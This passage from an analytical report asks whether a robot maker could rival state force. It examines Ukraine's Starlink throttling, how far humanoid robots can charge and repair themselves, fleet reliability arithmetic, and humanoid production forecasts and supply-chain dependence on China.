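A hacker, like the robots' manufacturer, would find it much easier to stop the robots than to make them fight. A government might therefore be able to hack and disable a fleet that it could not jam. But a foreign intelligence service could do the same, and a company could disable police robots if its engineers found a flaw in them.

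Disconnecting the fleet closes some routes of attack, but it also prevents the owner from sending updates to fix known flaws. If the owner keeps the connection, somebody else may be able to use it. Because the robots run the same software, a single flaw could affect all of them at once.

### A company with its own satellites

A firm that owns its communications network does not depend on phone companies that would obey an order to shut down. The leading example is SpaceX, which runs Starlink for civilian internet access and Starshield, a military-grade sister service. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, so one person already controls a satellite network and has strong influence over a maker of humanoid robots.

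Events in Ukraine in October 2026 show how much an army can come to depend on such a network. On the night of 13 October, the Ukrainian military's Starlink terminals on fast-moving drones began to lose their connections. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reports that connections dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at a time and that Ukrainian forces had to cancel some missions. By 15 October the terminals were working on the move again, but only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour.

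Nobody has established publicly who was responsible for the limits on Ukraine's Starshield service. Banco and Slattery (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, that the order came from within the administration. Their sources were two American officials and one Western official, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). A senior American official denied that President Trump had asked for the limits, and the White House described a "technical malfunction". CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* instead attributes the decision to Musk, citing people familiar with the matter. Musk said the use of Starshield was up to the US government. He also accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of the civilian service by using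 it for offensive strikes, and said this "loophole" was now closed (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*).

President Zelensky announced on 24 October that Starlink and Starshield were back to the speeds Ukraine needed, although Beskrestnov had told the Associated Press that the cap remained. Also in October, Ukraine's ambassador in Washington told Raufoglu, in *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*, that neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX had explained the restrictions. Limits were reported again in November. Axe (2026), in *Elon Musk Has Throttled Ukraine’s Satellite Communications, Again*, gives reported limits of 80 kilometres an hour for Starlink and 160 for Starshield. SpaceX told Ukraine that no restrictions were in place. American senators were still asking who had ordered the limits when Bellini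 (2026) reported their return in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine as senators demand to know*.

The cap mattered most for air defence. Axe writes that interceptor drones may have to reach 600 kilometres an hour to hit the fastest Russian weapons. Zelensky said that interceptors lost their connection above the cap and that Russian jet-powered drones were hitting electrical substations as a result (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). Andrii Biletskyi, a Ukrainian corps commander, said the October restrictions had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more. No independent count shows how many attacks got through because of the cap.

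If Musk made the decision, a private owner weakened a state's forces in the middle of a war without using robots. That would come close to rivalling state force, at least against a foreign state with no practical way to compel the company. If the White House gave the order, the company acted as an instrument of a stronger state. SpaceX did not defy its own government in either case. Doing so would be much harder, because its managers and engineers live mostly in the United States and American police could enter its control centres. Owning satellites also protects a fleet from an order to the phone companies, but not from jamming, because the satellites communicate by radio.

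Severini doubts that a government could really take over a firm like this. He argues that a modern defence company's value lies in its ability to keep inventing, and that the staff might leave after nationalisation. This is a serious objection in a long arms race, but in a week-long crisis the government would only need to switch the network off or keep it running as it was. Severini's better evidence is that SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription for controlling unmanned munitions during the recent war with Iran, and each drone ended up costing twice as much. SpaceX had bargaining power because the Pentagon had no quick substitute.

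States can reduce their dependence on companies by owning the networks and software their forces use. Russia is building its own satellite network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*. Bondar and Mande want the American military to own the software that directs its unmanned forces, partly to protect it from decisions by chief executives. Countries that can't afford their own satellites have fewer options, so a company's network could threaten their state forces well before its robots do.

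### A test with the links off

A fleet would cross this threshold if it could do nearly as much without outside signals as with them. Inspectors could measure its normal performance for three days, then cut every outside connection and assign similar jobs for another three. After the cutoff, they would also close some streets and lock some doors so that the robots had to change their plans. Completing 90 per cent as many jobs as before would be a reasonable pass mark for holding part of a capital. A separate trial with false positioning signals would show whether the robots could detect that a position reading was wrong.

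The wartime evidence falls far short of this three-day test, because it covers single strikes by machines that mostly do not return. A robot's battery also lasts much less than three days, so the fleet would have to find power during the test and keep its damaged machines working.

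## Self-charging and self-repair

Keeping robots powered and keeping them in working order are different problems, although makers tend to advertise the two together as round-the-clock operation. A robot that is active 16 hours a day and runs for four hours per charge uses 12 full charges in three days, but it may well go those three days without a breakdown.

Self-charging means that a robot finds a charger, connects itself and returns to work with a full battery. Battery swapping means that it exchanges an empty battery for a charged one, which gets it back to work sooner but requires more batteries than robots. Self-diagnosis detects a fault but does not repair it. Module replacement means taking off a faulty unit, such as a hand, and fitting a spare. True self-repair would cover the whole job for any fault, from detecting it to testing the repaired robot, without human help. A robot that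 can charge itself may still be unable to make simple repairs, such as tightening one of its own screws.

### What robots can already do for themselves

Robots that charge themselves are on the market. In March 2025 Agility Robotics announced that its Digit humanoid, which mostly moves bins in warehouses and factories, could dock itself at a charging station. At Figure's headquarters, seven Figure 03 humanoids step onto 2-kilowatt wireless docks when their batteries run low, and other robots take over their tasks. According to The Rundown Robotics, Figure has not disclosed what the tasks are.

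The Chinese company UBTECH sells a humanoid robot, the Walker S2, that changes its own battery within three minutes. *China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries* (Ngo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which the robot walks to a station, takes the empty battery out of its body, puts it in a charging dock and inserts a fresh one. People supply the station, the spare batteries and the electricity. UBTECH announced in November 2025 that it had begun mass production and delivery, with orders of more than 800 million yuan. UBTECH gives no success rate for the swaps.

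When one of Figure's robots detects a hardware or software fault in itself, it walks to a triage area and another robot replaces it, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Now Work 24/7, Never Calling in Sick* (2026). The work continues, but the owner needs spare robots, and the faulty one presumably waits for a technician.

Module replacement has so far been shown only in the laboratory. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reports that Agility's engineers have shown a Digit taking off one set of hands and attaching another. They want the robot to have the right tool for each job, and hands designed to come off are much easier to replace than a knee motor. Robots in the HandsOn simulations rarely managed precise fits, so repairs that require aligning small connectors are probably still beyond current robots.

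The research closest to self-repair comes from Columbia University. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) built robots out of identical motorised bars, each 28 centimetres long with a magnet at both ends. Six bars form a pyramid with a triangular base, and a seventh serves as a walking stick. In the repair test, the robot latched onto a spare bar and dropped its walking stick, which stood in for a bar that had lost power. It then toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare and moved off. The whole sequence took about seven minutes.

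An operator steered every physical test from a keyboard, sometimes by triggering preprogrammed movements. The researchers also supplied the spare bar, charged the batteries and built the slope the robot needed to pick up the spare. The discarded bar was not broken and could have been recharged. In another experiment, one robot lifted loose bars so that they could form a second robot, which worked three times in ten once the researchers had settled on a layout. The experiments show that a robot made of interchangeable parts can exchange one of them, but not that it can decide to do so or do it without human help.

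"Self-healing" can also refer to soft materials that close their own cuts. Scientific American describes an experimental robot from Cornell that repairs minor damage this way. The technique might one day repair a rubber fingertip, but not a broken gear. Added healing components can also make a robot heavier and increase its energy use, according to the review *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics*.

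### Hours per charge and hours per day

UBTECH said two to four hours of battery life was typical for full-size humanoids after customers criticised that of its companion humanoid, the U1 (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026). Other makers give similar figures, with about four hours for Figure 03 and up to four for Digit.

Some published figures are much higher because they measure hours worked per day rather than runtime on one charge. Demaitre (2026), in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, gives 16 hours for the current Digit and about 22 hours "on a charge" for the next model, the v5. Ticong describes the v5's target as more than 20 hours in a day, with rapid charging in between, which is far more plausible. The 16-hour figure also matches an earlier statement by Agility's chief executive, reported by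 The Robot Report, that Digit spends twice as long working as charging, which comes to 16 hours of work a day.

In Figure's longest endurance test, which ended in October 2026, a Figure 03 walked on a treadmill for nine days and covered about 560 kilometres, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). The company wanted to run the robot until it failed and find faults that short demonstrations miss. The robot drew its power from a cable, so the test is evidence about its legs but not its battery.

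### Many operating hours, few failure counts

To know how long a fleet would last, an outsider needs its mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the robots' total working hours divided by the number of breakdowns. Companies publish the hours but not the number of breakdowns.

Figure's own account of its BMW trial, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, reports 1,250 hours of running in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. That makes 125 shifts, or about six months of working days, so it seems that only one robot was working at a time. Part of the trial was practice, since Fortune (2025) found that until March 2025 a Figure robot there operated only outside production hours.

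Figure describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but does not say how many there were, how long repairs took or how many robots shared the work. "Minimal" might mean three failures in 1,250 hours, which would be an MTBF of about 420 hours, or ten, which would be an MTBF of 125 hours. Figure says the forearm failed most often. It packed a circuit board and moving cables into a tight, hot space, and Figure removed both from the next model.

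Figure describes the placement rate of over 99 per cent that Humanoid.guide reported as only a target, alongside a goal of zero human interventions per shift. Assembly Magazine noted that the company never said how well the robots met these goals. The estimate that a fleet of 10,000 such robots would need about 360 people to deal with misplaced parts therefore assumes that the robot met its placement target.

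In May 2026 three Figure 03 robots took turns sorting parcels for 200 hours, and Figure's chief executive said that none of them failed. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* gives the total as 249,560 parcels, or one every 2.9 seconds. A single robot had sorted one every 2.83 seconds in an earlier contest with an intern, so the three robots together did about 200 hours of one robot's work, not 600. That is too little to show a high mean time between failures. A model that failed every 100 hours on average would still have a 14 per cent chance of running for 200 hours without a failure.

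Agility has by far the most experience, with its 65,000 hours, but it has released no failure count either, though its finances offer some hints about reliability. According to a stock-market filing described in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), the company assumes each robot will last five years. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's reading of the same filing, puts the expected cost of servicing a robot at about $15,000 a year, including software. A robot that worked 16 hours a day with an MTBF of 500 hours would break down about 12 times a year, which would leave less than $1,300 per repair, so Agility must expect either fewer failures or cheap repairs.

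The five-year life is also uncertain. Agility wrote down its equipment by $2.8 million in 2025, and most of that equipment is robots already at work. Sankar suspects that older Digits are leaving service early. Agility did not say in its filing which equipment lost value, and robots can lose value by becoming obsolete as well as by breaking.

It is unclear from Chinese trials what should count as a failure. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes six AgiBot humanoids that started a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store in November 2026. Four finished, but one walked out of the shop after failing to get around a full rubbish bin, and another could not manage the shelf-stocking. Neither seems to have broken down physically, but the owner still lost a third of the workforce within a day. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that another AgiBot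 model worked for 140 continuous hours on an electronics line with a 99.9 per cent success rate, but that figure measures how well it did the task, not how often it needed repair.

There is also little data on individual parts. Pei concludes that evidence on the long-term reliability of robot hands is still limited, and cites one open-source hand that completed 10,000 consecutive cycles without failure. That is about 28 hours of work at one grasp every ten seconds.

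### Availability and survival

With technicians on hand, a fleet's readiness depends on how often robots fail and how quickly they return:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

A robot with a mean time between failures of 500 hours that works 16 hours a day fails about once every 31 days. If a repair takes one day, the robot is available 97 per cent of the time (31 ÷ 32). If waiting for a part extends the repair to ten days, availability drops to 76 per cent.

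Halving repair time raises a robot's availability as much as doubling the time between failures, and is often easier. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), by two Agility engineers, ranks quick recovery above preventing failures. This makes sense while technicians keep coming to work, but a company that relied on quick repairs to make up for fragile robots would struggle to keep them running if its technicians walked out.

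Without any repairs, the number of working robots after t hours of use is roughly

N(t) = N₀e^(−t/MTBF)

where N₀ is the number at the start. Take 10,000 robots that each work 16 hours a day, with an assumed MTBF of 500 hours. A week is 112 hours of use, which leaves about 8,000 of them (10,000 × e^(−112/500)). Thirty days is 480 hours, which leaves about 3,800. Because nobody outside the companies knows the real MTBF, the table also shows a worse and a better case.

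| Time without repairs | MTBF 100 hours | MTBF 500 hours | MTBF 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8,500 | 9,700 | 9,900 |
| 3 days | 6,200 | 9,100 | 9,800 |
| 7 days | 3,300 | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| 30 days | 80 | 3,800 | 7,900 |
| 90 days | 0 | 560 | 4,900 |

The formula assumes that a robot is equally likely to fail in any hour of its life. New machines usually fail more often than that because of hidden defects. Figure puts each new robot through thousands of squats and shoulder presses to expose them, and eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that just over 80 per cent pass the final inspection. Old machines wear out, so the last row of the table is probably too optimistic. A robot that pushes through barricades in the rain will also break more often than one that sorts parcels indoors.

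The formula could also be used to measure self-sustainment. A company could keep technicians out of a working site for 30 days, supply only electricity and boxed spares, and count the robots still working at the end. If the known MTBF were 500 hours, 38 per cent should survive without repairs, and any large excess would be due to repairs made by the robots.

### Hours, days and months

Self-repair would hardly affect a confrontation that lasted hours. Wagner's march towards Moscow lasted about a day. In that time, a fleet with an MTBF of 500 hours would lose about 3 per cent of its robots to breakdowns, which the owner could offset by sending 330 extra. Even the fragile fleet in the table would keep 85 per cent of its strength.

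Over several days in a capital, electricity becomes the main difficulty. Robots that charge themselves could not recharge if the government cut off the district's power. Robots that swap batteries could use ones charged in advance, but if each battery lasts two to four hours, a robot would need 12 to 24 of them to operate 16 hours a day for three days. A force of 1,000 would need at least 12,000 batteries, moved into the city beforehand. Standing guard uses less power than walking, so careful planning would make the batteries last longer. Breakdowns would remove only about 9 per cent of the force over the same three days.

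A fleet could not last through a months-long conflict without repairs. At an MTBF of 500 hours, about 3 per cent of the robots would break down each day, more than the 2 per cent daily losses assumed in the illustration of a national war. Keeping 10,000 robots running would mean 320 repairs a day. If each repair took a technician two hours, the company would need 80 technicians at work every day. If they refused to work, most of the fleet would be out of action within weeks. Forty robots could do the same work if they were as fast as the technicians, and 160 could do it if they were a quarter as fast. Even 160 robots would be less than 2 per cent of the fleet.

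### When parts and power come from outside

Columbia Engineering quotes Wyder as saying that truly autonomous robots must "physically sustain themselves". The research uses a looser definition, under which robots can't have outside help with assembly but can get energy and ready-made robot parts from elsewhere. A fleet that met this definition would still need suppliers, but not human mechanics.

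That would still be valuable to a company because parts can be stored. At 320 repairs a day and one module per repair, a month of fighting would use 9,600 modules, which would fit in a warehouse. The company would have to predict which parts would fail, and it might be wrong. Figure learned about its robots' forearm failures by running the robots at BMW for months.

Broken robots are another source of parts. Suppose that each robot has ten modules, all different and equally likely to fail. The nine good modules from one broken robot could then repair nine others, so only a tenth of breakdowns would permanently remove a robot from the fleet, and about 9,100 of the original 10,000 would still be working after 30 days. If every failure were in a forearm, each broken robot would have only one good forearm that could be used to repair another. Half of the breakdowns would then be permanent, and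 about 6,200 robots would remain (assuming that a forearm fits either side). Both results are far better than 3,800, and neither requires a delivery of parts.

Electricity is harder to store. If a third of a fleet of 10,000 robots were charging at any time on 2-kilowatt docks, the docks would draw up to 6.7 megawatts, as much as thousands of homes. The government could cut the grid connection in minutes. Generators would need regular fuel deliveries, and solar panels would cover tens of hectares that the company would have to defend. Self-repair would therefore do little for a company besieged at one site, but it would help much more if the company held territory with a power station.

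Even there, stocks of parts would run down over a long war, and unless robots could also make the parts, the company would depend on factories and their workers. But a company with a working robot factory might not need self-repair. If the factory delivered 320 new robots a day, or about 117,000 a year, the fleet would stay at full strength without repairs.

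## Mass production of robots

Replacing 320 broken humanoids a day instead of repairing them would take about 117,000 a year, more than twice the number that manufacturers worldwide are likely to ship in 2026. Manufacturers already produce other types of robot by the million.

### Output by type

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI in April 2026, estimates the 2025 output of five types of robot and the doubling time of their annual output on the trend since 2022.

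| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so companies can make a type of robot in very large numbers without gaining any coercive power. The estimate for robot arms is close to the count from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before.

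Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one. Companies buy robot dogs for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese makers sell their cheapest models for about $1,600, over 90 per cent less than Boston Dynamics charges. Humanoid output started from a few hundred a year, and it is much easier to double a few hundred than half a million. Most buyers also wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand may run out before demand for useful work replaces it.

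### Why the humanoid counts disagree

Market researchers disagree on how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The table splits the totals by maker to show where they differ. Its last column is approximate because it is what remains after subtracting the two largest makers.

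| Count | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

Smart Analytics and Counterpoint differ mainly in their figures for AgiBot and Unitree. IDC's figure for those two makers is low, but its total is the highest because it attributes about twice as many robots to smaller makers as the others do.

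Chinese industry groups give much higher numbers. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that one alliance counted more than 30,000 humanoids from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that Zhang Feng, head of a national industry group, put China's shipments at more than 40,000, or 97 per cent of the world total.

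Zhang's figure is roughly double the market researchers', and counting at different stages can't explain a gap that large. Liao notes that Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, so the choice of stage changes its figure by about 10 per cent. If Zhang's figure is right, and Counterpoint Research is right about AgiBot and Unitree, the other Chinese makers together shipped more than 23,000. That is conceivable if Zhang's group included small educational models or machines that others leave out. The definition of a humanoid is loose, since Counterpoint includes Galbot, which sells a two-armed robot on wheels. But Zhang's group did not disclose how it counted, and until it does, a range of 19,000 to 25,000 has better support.

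Counterpoint's third-quarter figures came out in early December. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports shipments of more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the quarter and more than 38,000 over nine months, which is below the number Zhang claimed for six months. AgiBot's share fell to 28.8 per cent from 43 per cent in the first half, mostly because UBTECH sold far more than before.

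If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000 robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts the previous year's total at 16,000, so output would have grown 3.4-fold in a year. That is a doubling time of about seven months (12 ÷ log₂ 3.4), only slightly slower than the trend in the Epoch study.

### What buyers do with them

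Few of these humanoids do factory work. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown of the first half, more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and "data production" (generating recordings to train other robots). Another 19 per cent served or guided visitors. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing 5 per cent, or about 4,000 robots between them. Koetsier reports similar figures from IDC, with 69 per cent of shipments going to places such as labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier.

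Smart Analytics put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent. This may differ so sharply from the other firms' figures because its "commercial" category includes robots that shops and event companies hire to entertain people, which the other firms list separately. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging how much work the robots do.

Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the third-quarter increase in global humanoid robot shipments to parks, shops and other public places. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint told reporters that factory and warehouse use was still mostly experimental. AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year, including one that demonstrates the tea ceremony.

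A thousand robots at one customer's sites outnumber the 900 scattered machines in the earlier example of a maker with a million sales, but they are clearly not a militia. The volume so far comes from jobs in which a robot can perform poorly without stopping a production line, and such jobs test few of the abilities needed in a confrontation.

### From annual output to one firm's fleet

Annual output counts the robots that makers build in a year. The working stock also includes survivors from earlier years:

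stock at year's end = stock at the start + new robots − scrapped robots

The International Federation of Robotics puts the working stock of industrial robots at 5 million at the end of 2025, up 9 per cent, so the year began with about 4.59 million. Adding 600,000 new robots would have brought the stock to 5.19 million, so about 190,000 must have left service. Nearly a third of the new robots therefore only replaced old ones.

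Humanoid robots are too new for scrapping to reduce their numbers much. If makers shipped 16,000 in 2025 and ship 54,000 in 2026, and a fifth of the first batch wears out, about 67,000 will be left, most of them less than a year old. When growth slows, the number in use settles at annual output multiplied by average working life. An industry making 500,000 humanoids a year, each lasting five years, would keep 2.5 million in use.

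One firm's fleet would be far smaller. A company that built a fifth of those 2.5 million robots and kept a tenth of its own output to lease out and operate would control 50,000, or 2 per cent of the stock. It might control many more if it retained control over the robots it sold. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), but it has sold many of them and has not published the number it operates.

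Companies also advertise their production capacity. UBTECH says that by the end of 2025 it could build more than 6,000 humanoids a year. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids that year.

### How quickly production could speed up

In the more important part of the Epoch study, Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work, so that buyers suddenly want almost unlimited numbers and money is no longer a constraint. To estimate how manufacturers would respond, they compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock in earlier emergencies. The last column divides the growth factor after the shock by the one before it.

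| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted attack drones, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

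The estimate uses a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the most comparable cases. Quadruped output doubles every ten months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Multiplying that annual growth by 1.4 would raise it to 3.2-fold and shorten the doubling time to about seven months. Multiplying it by 2.2 would shorten the doubling time to about five months. For older products such as drones and robot arms, the expected doubling time is 10 to 16 months.

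Drones, the only robots in the table, had the smallest speed-up. Growth was probably much faster in Ukraine than the worldwide average, as makers there started in small workshops and reached more than two million drones a year, but the small speed-up is still a reason to treat the upper end of the range cautiously. Synthetic rubber's speed-up was well above the range, though building the industry from almost nothing still took four years.

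These precedents also favour governments over companies. The wartime production rates were possible because states could order car factories to make tanks. A robot firm can outbid other manufacturers for plants and workers, but it can't command them, and it would have trouble spending its money if a court froze its accounts.

Building new factories takes time, however high the demand. Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to building trial cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although an American carmaker can convert an existing one in six to ten months.

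Agility's RoboFab plant provides a basis for estimating the size of the factories. It has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, though it currently makes perhaps 150 to 500. If its real limit is 6,000, each square foot yields about 0.09 robots a year, similar to a car factory's yield. Ten million humanoids a year would then require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

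Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take about 40,000 people to build those plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate for running them may be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 790,000. As Denain and Rivière note, larger plants should use labour more efficiently, but they would need more than six times RoboFab's floor area per worker to run with even 120,000 people. On either figure, a company that replaced its soldiers with robots would depend on many factory workers.

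### The gearbox ceiling

Robot production also depends on the supply of parts. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each major component with the number that goes into one robot. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that ten times as many robots would hardly affect their suppliers. Reducers, the gearboxes between motor and joint, would run short first. Torque sensors and the most precise position sensors would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

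Humanoids use several types of reducer. The planetary type, which suits load-bearing joints such as the thigh, sets the limit as follows:

3,000,000 planetary reducers a year ÷ 6 per humanoid = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, would also allow 500,000 robots a year, since the supply is 2 million a year and each robot uses 4. Strain wave reducers, which fit into wrists and fingers, would allow a million.

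This ceiling is well above present output. At six per robot, 54,000 humanoids need 324,000 planetary reducers, about 11 per cent of world supply. If output kept growing at its 2026 rate, however, humanoid makers would need the entire supply in about two years.

The true limit is lower than 500,000 because the calculation allocates every reducer to humanoids. If other customers kept half the supply, makers could build only 250,000. Dexterous hands could also lower the limit. The study's model robot has fairly simple hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (the units that move joints) in each hand. If complex hands tripled the number of reducers of every type that a robot needs, the 500,000 ceiling would fall to about 167,000. A company may therefore have to choose between many robots with grippers and fewer with dexterous hands. Physical Intelligence's success with simple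 pincers suggests that grippers would limit robots less than it once seemed.

Suppliers can also raise this limit by making more reducers. Reducers must be accurate to micrometres, but unlike computer chips they don't require clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding and taking market share from Japanese ones. Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase would be plausible, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

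### The Epoch scenario for 2030

To combine these limits, the study assumes the shock comes at the end of 2027. By then, makers would be producing about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year. Building factories would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of full-speed growth. The results are annual rates reached by the end of 2030, not totals for that year.

| Type | Clearly achievable | More ambitious |
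|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The wartime comparisons alone would support an estimate of 10 to 30 million humanoids, but Denain and Rivière chose a lower one because factories and reducers take time to build. They think that producing more than 15 million would require unusual luck and simple designs.

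The scenario depends heavily on its first assumption, that robots have learned to do most manual tasks. No robot could do this in late 2026, and demand becomes almost unlimited only once robots can. If that dexterity comes later, the demand shock will too. The study also assumes that ordinary people manage and staff the factories, and it leaves out any contribution from robots that build robots. Its numbers are too high if progress is slow and too low if it is fast. They are therefore more useful as a guide to what factories could do than as a forecast.

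### Dependence on China

Chinese makers dominate humanoid shipments. IDC puts their share of the world total in the first half of 2026 at 95 per cent, and Smart Analytics puts it at 97. The lower figure in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) seems to measure purchases by Chinese customers, since it matches the share that Koetsier attributes to them. If those customers bought only Chinese robots, Chinese makers sold about 4,000 machines abroad, or 17 per cent of the world total.

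American production is so small that estimates of it differ widely. Counterpoint estimated that Tesla had nearly 5 per cent of the 2025 market (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), which would be close to 800 robots. Omdia, another research firm, estimated that Tesla and Figure accounted for at most a few hundred robots each (Fortune, 2026). Tesla is converting part of its Fremont site to make Optimus, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, so its output could rise quickly once the line is running.

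China's hold on components may matter more than its share of finished robots. In a RUSI commentary, Urbanski writes that China makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and robot actuators, and that the parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much. China has tightened export controls on rare earths, the raw materials for these magnets, since 2025. Urbanski writes that Optimus production stopped for lack of magnets.

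The American government has begun to treat this dependence as a danger. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs to a list of equipment it considers a security risk (Miller, *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*, 2026). New models can no longer get the approval they need for import or sale. Models approved earlier may stay on the market, and makers can apply for exemptions (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026). The FCC warned that foreign suppliers could "disrupt or degrade the supply chains at a time of their choosing" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here's why*, 2026).

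The ban protects American robot makers from Chinese competitors but does not supply them with magnets. An American company that defied Washington would need parts from China, which would have to come through ports that Washington controls. It could stockpile magnets beforehand, since they are small and keep well, but the stockpile would limit how many robots it could build, and the company could not know how many it would need in a long conflict. American state forces have a similar weakness. According to RUSI, more than 80,000 components in American weapons rely on minerals under Beijing's control. If China stopped selling to both sides, the company's disadvantage would be smaller than it first appears, although the army already has its weapons.

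A Chinese robot maker has its suppliers, factories and customers close together, and it can expand faster than companies elsewhere. But they are all under the authority of one government, which subsidises the industry, buys some of its robots and draws firms such as Unitree into supplying the army. Officials could halt a company's business long before it had built a robot army, much as they halted new permits for driverless vehicles after the Wuhan failure. The firms with the most robots therefore seem the least likely to challenge their own state.

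A Chinese robot maker might be a threat to a smaller foreign country that had bought its robots and let it update their software. But the Chinese government could order the firm to act or forbid it from acting, so the smaller country would in effect be facing China, much as Indian rulers who fought the East India Company often faced Crown regiments as well.

### The volume that would matter

A company might need only a few hundred robots to obstruct police at one factory, and could try to hold part of a capital with several thousand. AgiBot alone has built 20,000, so production volume doesn't prevent a company from rivaling state force at either scale, even if no single company yet operates that many humanoids.

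In the earlier illustration, a fleet of 100,000 robots fighting a country's armed forces needed 730,000 replacements a year, more than 13 times the likely world output of humanoids in 2026. Building them would also take 4.4 million planetary reducers, nearly one and a half times the present world supply. On those assumptions, a single company would have to make several hundred thousand humanoids a year, for as long as the fighting lasted, to rival a national force.

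IDC puts the average price of a humanoid robot at just under $30,000. If an attack drone costs $2,000, an army could use about 15 drones on each robot before spending more than the robot cost. Ukrainian units with partly autonomous drones reportedly need only one or two per target. A company that tried to win a national war with humanoids would probably lose them faster than any factory in the Epoch scenario could economically replace them.

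Drones were the first robots built in military quantities. Ukraine built about 4 million drones and ground robots in 2025, according to RUSI. But many attack drones are used only once, so the number in service at any time is small compared with the number built each year. If the average drone survived for a week after delivery, building 4 million a year would keep only about 77,000 in service. Soldiers still fly most of these drones and could refuse to.

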